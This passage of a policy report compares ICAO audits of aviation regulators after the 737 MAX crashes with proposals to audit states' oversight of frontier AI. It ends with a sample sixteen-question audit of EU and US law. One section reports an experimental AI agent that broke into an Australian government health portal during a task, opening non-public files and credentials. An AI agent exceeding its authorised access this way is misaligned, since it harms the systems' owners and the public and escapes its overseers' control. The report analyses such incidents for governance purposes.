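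Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway tail control. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The pilots followed part of the procedure by cutting off electric power to the tail control, but at high speed they could not move it by hand. When they restored power, MCAS activated again.

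China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March. By then 59 airlines had 387 of them. ICAO played no part in these decisions, and its procedure for significant safety concerns would have been hard to apply, because the 737 MAX formally met the minimum requirements.

### Setting the findings beside the audit

The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had spread information about MCAS across several documents and had not evaluated the system as one complete function. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its own employees who were doing the FAA's work.

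The inspector general's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the process and its guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

All of these subjects fall within ICAO's eight critical elements. The table sets the main findings beside the matching parts of the audit:

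| What investigators found | Matching part of the audit | What an ICAO auditor would probably have seen |
|---|---|---|
| FAA engineers did not understand the final version of MCAS | Type certification (element 6) | A detailed procedure, and files indicating that staff had followed it |
| Boeing put pressure on employees who acted for the FAA, and some of them did not pass on what they knew | Surveillance of people to whom the authority delegates work (element 7) | A programme for supervising delegated work, and records of FAA audits of Boeing |
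| The FAA had no effective method of deciding how many staff it needed to oversee delegation | Staffing (element 3) | The same gap, which the inspector general had described publicly in 2015 |
| FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example on protecting the MAX's rudder cables | Guidance on conflicts of interest (element 3) | Written ethics guidance |
| The FAA let the MAX fly on after estimating that more crashes were likely | Resolution of safety issues (element 8) | A documented risk assessment, an emergency directive and a planned software fix |

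The staffing question is the most likely to have produced a finding. If ICAO had audited the United States in 2016, its auditors could have read the inspector general's report and marked the FAA down. The FAA would have had to propose a correction, and might have assigned more engineers to oversee Boeing.

Delegation is harder to judge. Annex 19 requires states to supervise the people they designate to do oversight work, and ICAO reports that somewhat fewer than half of states still have no effective process for this in airworthiness. The FAA had a process, but an auditor would have had to decide whether it worked, which takes more than checking that inspections took place on schedule. The best evidence, such as the result of the 2012 simulator test, was in Boeing's files.

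ICAO's "show me" approach has a weakness here, because the FAA's engineers relied on safety documents that described an earlier, less powerful version of MCAS. An auditor who read them would have seen a complete assessment of a system that Boeing no longer planned to install.

### How far the score could have fallen

ICAO's questions about designing and building aircraft apply to the United States, though not to most states. If auditors had looked much harder and failed the FAA on all of them, those failures would still have accounted for only part of the 186 questions on airworthiness, which also cover repair shops, aircraft registration and airlines' maintenance.

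The calculation below starts from 718 satisfactory answers out of 790, or 90.9 per cent. It assumes that all 790 questions in the 2020 edition apply, that 60 of them concern design and manufacturing, and that the FAA had previously passed every question it now fails.

| Further questions failed | Satisfactory answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 718 of 790 | 90.9% |
| The 5 subjects in the table above, at one question each | 713 of 790 | 90.3% |
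| 20 questions on certification, delegation and staffing | 698 of 790 | 88.4% |
| All 60 on design and manufacturing | 658 of 790 | 83.3% |
| All 186 on airworthiness | 532 of 790 | 67.3% |

A regulator that failed all 60 questions about designing and building aircraft would still score 83 per cent, well above the world average of about 69. Its score would fall to roughly that average only if it failed every airworthiness question. Failing the 60 would show more clearly in ICAO's separate airworthiness score, which could then be no higher than 126 out of 186, or 67.7 per cent. But if the FAA failed only the five questions, even its airworthiness score could be above 97 per cent.

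The equal weights are particularly unsuitable for a state that certifies aircraft used around the world. A mistake by the Colombian authority in overseeing an airline mainly endangers people on that airline's routes, while a mistake in certifying an aircraft endangers passengers wherever that aircraft flies. In this case, it endangered passengers in Indonesia and Ethiopia, whose own authorities had largely relied on the FAA's work.

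### Reforms and the door-plug accident

The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors, activated only once each time the nose was too high, and could never overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training. It had already stopped Boeing from issuing the airworthiness certificate each new MAX needs before delivery.

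In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and requires the FAA to review critical design features before delegating work on them. The act also lets the FAA fine a company whose managers interfere with employees doing the agency's work. The FAA says on its page *Safety*, last updated in January 2025, that it now delegates less to manufacturers, looks in detail at how aircraft systems interact and uses independent experts more.

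These reforms dealt mainly with design. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the panel in the factory for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place.

The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft, limited production of the MAX to 38 a month and sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories. In the six-week audit that followed, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, The New York Times reported.

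The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, held Boeing mainly responsible in June 2025. It also blamed the FAA, whose surveillance and audits had not made Boeing deal with repeated problems with how workers recorded removing parts. The inspector general had reached a similar conclusion in October 2024, in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective*, and made 16 recommendations.

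Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA also continued to face pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who acted for the agency to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

Later that month the FAA nevertheless began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. In October the agency raised the production limit to 42 a month. It said its reviews of Boeing's production justified both steps.

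The FAA's staffing problems extend beyond Boeing. In February 2026 the inspector general called the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines "insufficient", Shepardson reported for Reuters. The FAA had sometimes inspected by video because it had too few inspectors to go in person.

### ICAO's audit in 2024

ICAO's auditors arrived six months after the door-plug accident. According to the FAA, they gave the United States a score of 89.08 per cent and raised no significant safety concern. The Air Current called the lack of such a concern a win for an agency under heavy criticism for its oversight of Boeing, its shortage of air traffic controllers and a rise in close calls at airports.

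The new score was 1.8 points below the recalculated score from 2007, a net difference of about 14 questions. About 85 answers were unsatisfactory, and several of them may concern Boeing, but the overall score cannot show whether they do.

The audit team had 12 members from ten countries, The Express Tribune reported. According to ICAO's slides, they had nine working days for the audit. They had 790 questions to cover, or about seven per auditor per day. The FAA, which they were auditing, was responsible for 1,420 approved manufacturers, 4,945 repair stations and 74 organisations with delegated authority, one of which was Boeing.

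American officials had begun preparing 18 months earlier. They held mock audits, looked for weaknesses and tried to correct them. They complained that the auditors did not coordinate with one another and asked for large amounts of evidence at short notice, and that nobody on site could settle disagreements about consistency. These complaints come from the party under audit, but they fit with the audit team being short of time.

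### Whether the audit missed the problem

In 2018 ICAO was still publishing a score based on its 2007 audit as its current assessment of the United States. That is a fairer criticism than saying the audit missed the MAX's problems, which is misleading because the aircraft did not yet exist.

An old score can be badly misleading. Canada scored 95 in 2005 but 64 when ICAO audited it again, according to AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit*.

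But the age of the audit cannot be the whole explanation, because the overall score hardly changed in the 2024 audit, which followed two fatal crashes, several critical investigations and the door-plug accident. A US audit in 2016 would probably have produced a similar score, perhaps with a useful finding about staffing.

The FAA might have improved enough by 2024 to deserve its score. The inspector general's report three months later makes this doubtful for the oversight of Boeing's factories, but the FAA may have been doing well at most of its other work. An overall score of 89 per cent is compatible with a serious weakness in overseeing the largest American aircraft manufacturer.

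### Whether an audit of a state should judge one aircraft

A defender of ICAO could reply that its auditors check whether a state has a system for certifying aircraft, and never set out to judge the 737 MAX. The defender could add that no team could repeat five years of engineering work in two weeks. Canadian airlines and their regulator made a related argument after Canada's poor result, saying that the audit was about regulatory oversight and that Canadian aviation remained among the safest in the world.

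This is a good answer to anyone who expected auditors to find the flaw in MCAS. It is a less convincing answer to the investigations, because they criticised the FAA's oversight as well as the aircraft. They found too few specialists, weak supervision of delegated work and poor communication between the FAA's offices, all of which an audit of a state's oversight is supposed to find.

The distinction also matters less for design than for airlines. The FAA oversees thousands of airlines and other operators, so one bad decision about one of them is weak evidence of how it oversees the rest. It certifies few new large airliners, and the MAX was one of its most important projects of the decade. If its system did not work for the MAX, a sound general procedure is not very reassuring.

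### Meeting the requirements without being independent

The explanation best supported by the evidence is that the FAA met most of ICAO's requirements but depended too much on Boeing. It had laws, procedures, trained engineers and a programme for supervising delegated work. But it needed Boeing's employees to do most of the certification work and Boeing's documents to understand how the aircraft would behave. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts.

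Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX complied with the regulations. The House committee replied that if two compliant aircraft could crash within five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed.

ICAO's standards require more independence for accident investigators than for officials who oversee the industry. Investigators must be able to work without taking instructions from anyone, and ICAO found that only 44 per cent of states had set up an independent investigation authority. Under Annex 19, the state must give oversight officials guidance on ethics and conflicts of interest. A regulator can meet that requirement with a good handbook and a training course, even if it could not certify an airliner without the manufacturer's staff.

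ICAO could ask tougher questions. Auditors might examine how ten technical disputes between the authority and a manufacturer ended, or interview the manufacturer's employees who do delegated work without their managers present. They could also check how often the authority had taken back delegated work. These tests would need more time and specialists than ICAO now has, and some states would object.

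A lack of independence explains only part of the failure. Boeing withheld information, and even a fully independent regulator can be deceived. If more FAA engineers had worked directly on MCAS, they would have been more likely to notice the 2016 change, but nobody can be sure they would have.

### Whether one failure can refute a score

The score is useful if states scoring 90 have fewer certification failures than states scoring 60, even though some high-scoring states will still fail occasionally. The United States also had a very good airline safety record in the years before the crashes, so anyone who took its high score as a sign of safe domestic flying would have been roughly right.

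The case is still some evidence against the score as a guide to design oversight. Suppose a state scoring 91 would have a 5 per cent chance of a failure like this in a decade if the score were informative, and a 15 per cent chance if it were not. A failure would then triple the odds that the score is uninformative. Somebody who had been fairly confident in the score should become less confident, but need not abandon it. These percentages are invented, and different ones would give a different answer.

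More cases would help, but there will never be many, because only a handful of authorities certify large airliners and most other states have no design questions to answer. The MAX case will therefore remain a substantial share of the evidence on whether ICAO's audits can identify a weak certifier of aircraft.

The 737 MAX alone shows that a score above 90 is not enough for other countries to accept a state's aircraft designs without reviewing them. European regulators seem to have reached the same conclusion. They reviewed the aircraft's flight controls independently before letting it back into service in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

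## Proposals to audit states' oversight of AI

Governments can keep out foreign aircraft, as Europe did with the 737 MAX, but they have less control over foreign AI systems, which can reach their websites over the internet without permission. In 2023 two groups of researchers proposed that an international organisation check how well states oversee AI developers, partly on ICAO's model. An incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates why a government might want this.

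### An American AI agent on an Australian government website

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental agent, an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. It had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and it opened non-public files.

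Emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament show who knew about this and when:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
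| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia, and the agency received the news 83 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay. But his own government had not noticed the breach and then took a day and a half to open the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the matter.

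The damage seems to have been small. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened patients' records. But Australia has to rely heavily on OpenAI for such facts, and the company's account changed. Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. By the end of the month, OpenAI said the agent had accessed some, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It also said its models had gained access to systems at three other Australian agencies. The company may have learned more as it investigated, but no Australian official could search its records to check.

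An American authority would be much better placed to do that. Australia could pass its own law, and Information Age reports that the government is considering one for 2027. Australia now has no federal oversight of AI models, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). She wants companies operating in Australia to report regularly on how they test their agents. Even with such a law, Australian inspectors would struggle to supervise an experiment in another country.

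So Australia's safety depends partly on a foreign regulator whose work it cannot see, much as Chile's does when a Colombian airliner lands in Santiago. An audit of American oversight could show Australia whether any US authority had the power to inspect OpenAI's training runs, whether it had ever used that power, and whether companies had to report incidents promptly. The audit would not have stopped this agent, but it could have shown beforehand whether anyone outside the company was watching.

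### Jurisdictional certification

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest version of the idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, or "jurisdictions", instead of companies or models. States would then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states. They left out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services because they expected arms control to take much longer. They focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety.

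The organisation would first need standards for states to meet. Trager and colleagues sketch a set under which each state would license three kinds of activity:

- Developing and deploying large models. A developer would have to describe its training methods, data and hardware to the national regulator before it trained a model. The authors suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training.
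- Running a company that trains such models. To get a licence, the company would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
- Running a large data centre, for example one with more than 1,000 specialised chips. The operator would have to account for its chips, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

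To certify a state, the organisation would check whether the state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The state's own regulator would normally deal with the developers. This respects national sovereignty and limits how many foreigners see a company's trade secrets. A small state without such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its developers, but the state would still have to impose any penalties.

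That service would be useful, but it would create a conflict of interest, because the organisation would be judging its own monitoring when it certified a small state. ICAO's regional offices, which help states correct findings, have a milder version of this problem.

If a state failed, certified states would stop importing its AI and products made with that AI. They could also stop selling it chips, models and other things it needs to develop AI. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. Under ICAO's system, by contrast, each state can decide whether to act on a significant safety concern in another. The condition would make it harder for governments to leave enforcement to others. But Trager and colleagues admit that it would also make the agreement harder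 to launch, and that if a few important markets left, others could follow.

### What the proposal borrows

Trager and colleagues drew on three organisations. Besides ICAO, these are the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing:

| Part of the proposal | Where it comes from |
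|---|---|
| Auditing states instead of companies | All three |
| Checking whether the rules achieve results | FATF, which assesses countries on 11 outcomes |
| Naming states that fall short | FATF's "black" and "grey" lists, the nearest thing it has to certification |
| Restricting access to markets | The FAA's use of ICAO standards, and ports that turn away or detain ships from states that break IMO rules |
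| Requiring states to write enforcement into their own laws | Some of the maritime rules that IMO oversees |
| Helping weak regulators improve | ICAO and IMO |
| Withholding chips and other inputs | Export control groups for missiles and for nuclear, chemical and biological technology |

The FATF's focus on outcomes may be the most valuable contribution, because the FAA's procedures did not prevent the agency's failure over the 737 MAX. An auditor might ask how often a regulator had found a dangerous fault that the developer had missed. That question would be harder to mark than one about whether a manual exists, but it would also be harder to prepare for with paperwork.

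Trager and colleagues say that a state would need "full compliance" to be certified, whereas ICAO does not declare that any state has passed. Under ICAO's scoring, a full-compliance rule would exclude almost every state, since even South Africa, which ranks near the top, scores only 95 per cent. An AI organisation would have to set a pass mark or choose a short list of essential requirements. The FAA's two categories are a closer precedent for certification.

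The paper argues that the success of the older organisations makes its proposal more credible. It notes that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown several thousandfold. This is weak support for audits, because they were not mandatory for most of that period. The paper's figures for the FATF are more relevant. In 2022, 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. That suggests that states change their laws under this kind of pressure, but the paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result.

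The Australian case shows a gap in the scheme. If OpenAI's agent used a model above the training threshold, the standards would have covered it even though the company had not released it. But the licence conditions that Trager and colleagues list do not include telling a foreign government about an incident, which Albanese complained OpenAI had done too late. A ban on imports would not have kept the agent out either, because Australia had not imported it. The prospect of losing foreign customers might still have given the United States and OpenAI a reason to supervise such tests more closely.

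### Self-reporting, audits and inspections

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published a month before that proposal, considered a similar organisation as one of four that the world might need. Trager, Ho and the political scientist Allison Carnegie worked on both papers, so the two are not independent. The earlier paper is more cautious. Its proposed organisation would set standards and help states adopt them, but would only "possibly" monitor whether they complied.

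Ho and colleagues rank the options for monitoring by intrusiveness. The least intrusive is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. ICAO, IMO and the FATF fall in the middle, as they examine states' rules and in some cases how states enforce them. The most intrusive option is for international inspectors to look for large data centres and visit them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

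Auditing regulators is a compromise between relying on states' own reports and sending inspectors into data centres. Self-reporting would have been little use to Australia if the American authorities did not know about the agent either. Inspectors in OpenAI's data centres might have learned more than any auditor of a regulator, but the United States would be much less likely to admit them.

The paper also suggests rewards for taking part. States that joined might get access to advanced AI or computing power, or financial and technical help with meeting the standards. This could matter to poorer countries, for which joining would otherwise bring mainly costs. Many states that are not full members of the FATF follow its standards anyway, because they consider them in their own interest.

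Ho and colleagues also mention import restrictions, which they compare with the way states "prohibit flights from jurisdictions without ICAO-certification". The comparison overstates how strict the aviation system is, because even a Category 2 rating from the FAA allows existing flights to continue. Aviation is therefore a weaker precedent for an automatic ban than the comparison suggests.

### Whether powerful states would take part

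One objection is that the countries with the most advanced AI would refuse. Trager and colleagues take this seriously, noting that the great powers have similar interests in aviation safety and in keeping nuclear weapons from other states, but rather different interests in AI. A government might use the organisation to learn what a rival's companies can do, and the rival would want to prevent that.

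They reply that national regulators would keep most secrets within their own countries, and that the organisation could reserve seats on its board for the leading AI states, as the IAEA does for the most advanced nuclear ones. A small group of willing states could also start without a treaty and admit others later. They also think the great powers do share some interests, because all of them want to avoid a global catastrophe and to prevent smaller groups from being able to threaten them with AI.

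Events in 2026 have strengthened the objection. On 21 September, Australia and more than 20 other countries backed a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI models, The Straits Times reported. Days later, Albanese told the UN General Assembly that the UN's mission "cannot be entrusted solely to the great powers", according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026). But President Donald Trump rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together, AAP News reported in *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*. A government that opposes limits on AI might still accept an audit of its regulators, and a later president may think differently. For now, though, the United States, the state Australia would most like to have audited, seems unlikely to volunteer.

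ICAO's history is only limited reason to expect states to accept audits of their AI oversight, because pressure from the FAA probably helped ICAO win their consent. With AI, the United States would be the main target of such pressure instead of its source. According to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce, private investors put about $47 billion into AI in the United States in 2022, compared with $1.35 billion in Australia. The figures are dated, but many of the leading developers are still American. An Australian ban on American AI might hurt Australian businesses more than it would hurt OpenAI.

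A larger group would have more influence. If the European Union, Japan, India and others all required certification, American companies would have a strong commercial reason to want it, and might lobby Washington as airlines lobby governments that the FAA has downgraded. Trager and colleagues likewise say the scheme's success depends on most large markets adopting it. But every member would have to accept going without some of the best AI systems while it waited.

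Starting with a small group of like-minded states would avoid this problem at first, because they trust one another more and could agree faster. However, both papers warn that states left out may be reluctant to accept rules they did not help write. A group without the United States or China would also mainly audit the regulators that matter least for frontier AI.

### Agreeing on standards

ICAO's mandatory audits could draw on more than half a century of agreed standards. AI has no comparable standards, so critics could reasonably ask what an auditor would check.

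Trager and colleagues accept that certification cannot begin until states agree on minimum standards. They propose to settle the organisation's structure separately and sooner, within six months of an international summit, and note that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. They also think some standards are achievable. For example, regulators could agree to test whether a model is biased, or whether it will give instructions for a terrorist attack, without knowing how a company built it.

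Other standards would go out of date quickly, including Trager and colleagues' own threshold of 10²⁴ operations, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would take about 6 × 10²² in 2027, a sixteenth as much, and its developer would no longer need a licence. Trager and colleagues say that regulators would have to adjust the threshold. To do that well, regulators would have to know how efficient the latest methods are, which companies may want to keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate this from the computation a model used and its test results, without learning the methods themselves.

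ICAO's two-year process for adopting a standard would be too slow for AI. Ho and colleagues suggest working with expert groups that can move faster, and letting a few leading states deal with urgent risks first. Both would save time but allow less consultation, and a state is more likely to resent failing an audit against a rule that others wrote in a hurry.

Standards for regulators might be an easier place to start, since they need not change with every new model. An auditor could ask whether a regulator has enough technical staff, whether it can enter a developer's premises, and whether it must tell other governments about incidents that affect them. These questions resemble ICAO's, and the last would address what happened to Australia. The answers would not show whether the regulator's technical judgements were sound.

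### Applying trade bans to software

Aircraft are easy to stop at a border, but AI often crosses borders unseen. Suppose an engineer in an uncertified country uses a local chatbot to write some of the code for a lift's control system. A manufacturer in a certified country buys the code and sells the lift to Australia. Strictly speaking, Australia should not admit the lift, but no customs officer could tell that the chatbot had written some of its code.

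Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and say the rules would have to develop further. They point to timber certification, in which auditors follow wood from the forest to the shop, and to techniques for marking digital files with their origin. These methods might help a company prove where its AI came from, but they are less likely to catch a company that wants to hide the origin, or someone who downloads and copies a free model.

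A narrower ban seems more practical. A government could forbid companies from selling access to models from an uncertified state, since it can find and fine a large company that sells subscriptions. Restricting chips would be easier still, because chips are physical and only a few countries make the most advanced ones. But threatening to withhold chips could hardly make those countries comply, since they make the chips themselves. Chip restrictions would therefore work best against states that are not at the frontier.

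The bans would also have to survive international trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, provided that governments do not use them as disguised protectionism. They expect that a ban might have to pass a four-part test:

1. How important is the interest that the ban protects?
2. How much does the ban contribute to protecting it?
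3. How severely does it restrict trade?
4. Is a less restrictive alternative reasonably available?

According to the paper, agreed international standards would help a ban pass, as long as it reduced the risks. The fourth question looks the hardest. A developer with an excellent safety record in an uncertified state could argue that Australia should test its model instead of banning it because of the developer's government. A Category 2 rating also penalises good airlines, but an import ban would be harsher because it would end the developer's business in Australia.

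### Who would control the organisation

If an organisation could shut a country out of the AI market, companies might try to weaken its standards, and governments might use it to punish rivals. Russia already accuses ICAO of being used to punish rivals, though ICAO can do much less to Russia than such an organisation could.

Companies would have influence over an AI organisation from the start, because most of the people who understand frontier AI work for a few companies, and the organisation would have to recruit from that small pool. Company employees also helped write both proposals, though that does not make their arguments wrong. *International Governance of Civilian AI* has two authors who worked at Microsoft, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* has three who worked at Google DeepMind.

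Trager and colleagues would put experts, campaign groups, and states with and without frontier AI on the board. They cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members so that industry cannot outvote the other two groups. Staff could serve limited terms, with regional quotas. Trager and colleagues also think a permanent secretariat independent of the members is important for an organisation's credibility.

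These measures would make it harder for one company or government to take control of the board, but they would do less to reduce dependence on the industry's knowledge, which was the FAA's problem with Boeing. An auditor who has to ask a developer what a safety test means cannot easily judge whether the national regulator understood the test. Term limits could increase that dependence if experienced staff had to leave and developers offered them their next jobs.

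## Drafting an audit of a state's AI oversight

Anyone can try ICAO's method on AI without first founding an organisation. The audit below has sixteen questions, two for each of the eight critical elements, and answers them for the European Union and the United States using the laws as they stood in December 2026. It is an invented illustration, and no government or international body has adopted its questions. ICAO does not score a state from documents alone, so the percentages only illustrate how such a score would work.

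The EU is not a state, but its central institutions supervise the developers of general-purpose AI models, so the audit treats it as one.

### AI counterparts of the eight elements

| Critical element | In aviation | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | A law that lets inspectors into hangars and files | A law that gives an authority power over developers and access to their models |
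| 2. Specific regulations | Detailed rules that conform to the Annexes | Detailed duties to test models, protect them from theft and report incidents |
| 3. State system and functions | A civil aviation authority with money and staff | An AI authority with money and staff |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Trained inspectors | People who can evaluate a model and understand the developer's own tests |
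| 5. Technical guidance and tools | Inspectors' manuals and equipment | Test procedures, secure computers and guidance for developers |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before an airline may fly | Checks before a developer may train or release a model |
| 7. Surveillance | Repeated inspections of the airline | Repeated checks on models in use, including those only the developer's staff can use |
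| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Making the airline repair a defect | Making the developer correct a fault, or restrict or withdraw a model |

Most of these elements are easy to apply to AI. For element 7, the Annex 19 text that ICAO reproduces calls for inspections, audits and monitoring "on a continuous basis". This suits AI well, because the model behind a chatbot may change within three months while the chatbot's name stays the same, whereas an aircraft type can fly for decades with few changes.

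Approval is harder to apply to AI than to aviation. An airline can't carry passengers until it has its certificate, but a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was still experimental, so a check at release would have come too late. This is a good reason to require a licence before training, as Trager and colleagues proposed.

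### Sixteen questions and the evidence for them

| | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Does a law give an authority power over the developers of the most capable models? | The law, and its definition of the developers it covers |
| 1b | Can the authority examine any of these models, including those still in testing? | The clauses on access, compared with a list of what staff need to see |
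| 2a | Must developers assess severe risks from their models and act on the results? | The binding rules |
| 2b | Do the rules set a minimum level of safety for every developer? | A rule specific enough for two auditors to reach the same verdict |
| 3a | Does an authority have the task of overseeing these developers? | Its founding law or decree |
| 3b | Does it have enough staff and money? | A workload calculation, the budget and a list of vacancies |
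| 4a | Has the state set minimum qualifications for the people who assess developers? | Published criteria |
| 4b | Do these people meet them? | A sample of recruitment and training files |
| 5a | Has the government published technical guidance for developers? | The guidance and its date |
| 5b | Can the authority test a model without relying on the developer? | Manuals, computers and the record of a test it has run |
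| 6a | Does a developer need approval before releasing a model? | The approval procedure, and files on recent models |
| 6b | Must someone independent check the developer's safety assessment before release? | The rule, and the reviewer's notes on recent models |
| 7a | Must developers report serious incidents promptly? | The rule, and the authority's log of reports |
| 7b | Does the authority inspect developers according to a plan? | This year's plan, and files from completed inspections |
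| 8a | Can the authority fine a developer and, if necessary, stop it from offering a model? | The law on penalties and orders |
| 8b | Do developers correct the faults that the authority finds? | A sample of cases, from discovery to correction |

Several questions follow ICAO's closely. Question 1b adapts ICAO's question about inspectors' access to hangars and workshops, and 3b resembles its question about aerodrome staff. As in ICAO's audits, partial compliance gets no credit.

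An auditor can answer eleven of the questions from legal texts and published guidance. The other five (3b, 4b, 5b, 7b and 8b) normally require an authority's internal records, so a desk audit must leave most of them unanswered.

### European law

The European answers are based on the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office.

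The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through its interface or source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

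The EU still fails four questions. It fails the one on access because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so an experimental agent might fall outside the Act. It fails both questions on approval because a developer only has to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold. The developer does not have to wait for an answer, and the Act does not require an outside reviewer to check the developer's assessment before release.

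The fourth failure is the lack of a minimum level of safety. Article 55 requires developers to reduce the risks, but not to any particular level. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is much more detailed, but signing it is voluntary, and it lets developers that sign define how much risk they will accept.

The EU passes the audit question on qualifications because Article 68 requires the experts on its scientific panel, whom the Commission can appoint to test models, to have technical expertise and be independent of developers. But the question covers everyone who assesses developers, so a stricter auditor might also want to see criteria for the Commission's own staff.

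### American law

There is little to audit at the federal level. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that two members of Congress, one from each party, had released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", which would make the federal government license private organisations to audit large developers. The marks below assume that it remained a draft. The voluntary White House accord doesn't change the marks, because it gives no authority enforceable powers.

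Three states have passed laws on frontier AI:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, safety frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
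| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the differences in deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes those in audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed January 2027 as the starting date when checked on 10 November. Therefore, only California's law was fully in operation in December 2026.

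The three laws have much in common. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical safety frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks.

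The law applies to models that operate in New York even if the developer is elsewhere, so it should reach most large American developers. But it lets each developer decide what its own framework requires. A bill published by the New York State Senate would require the new office to set minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028, which suggests that at least one senator also considers this a gap in the law.

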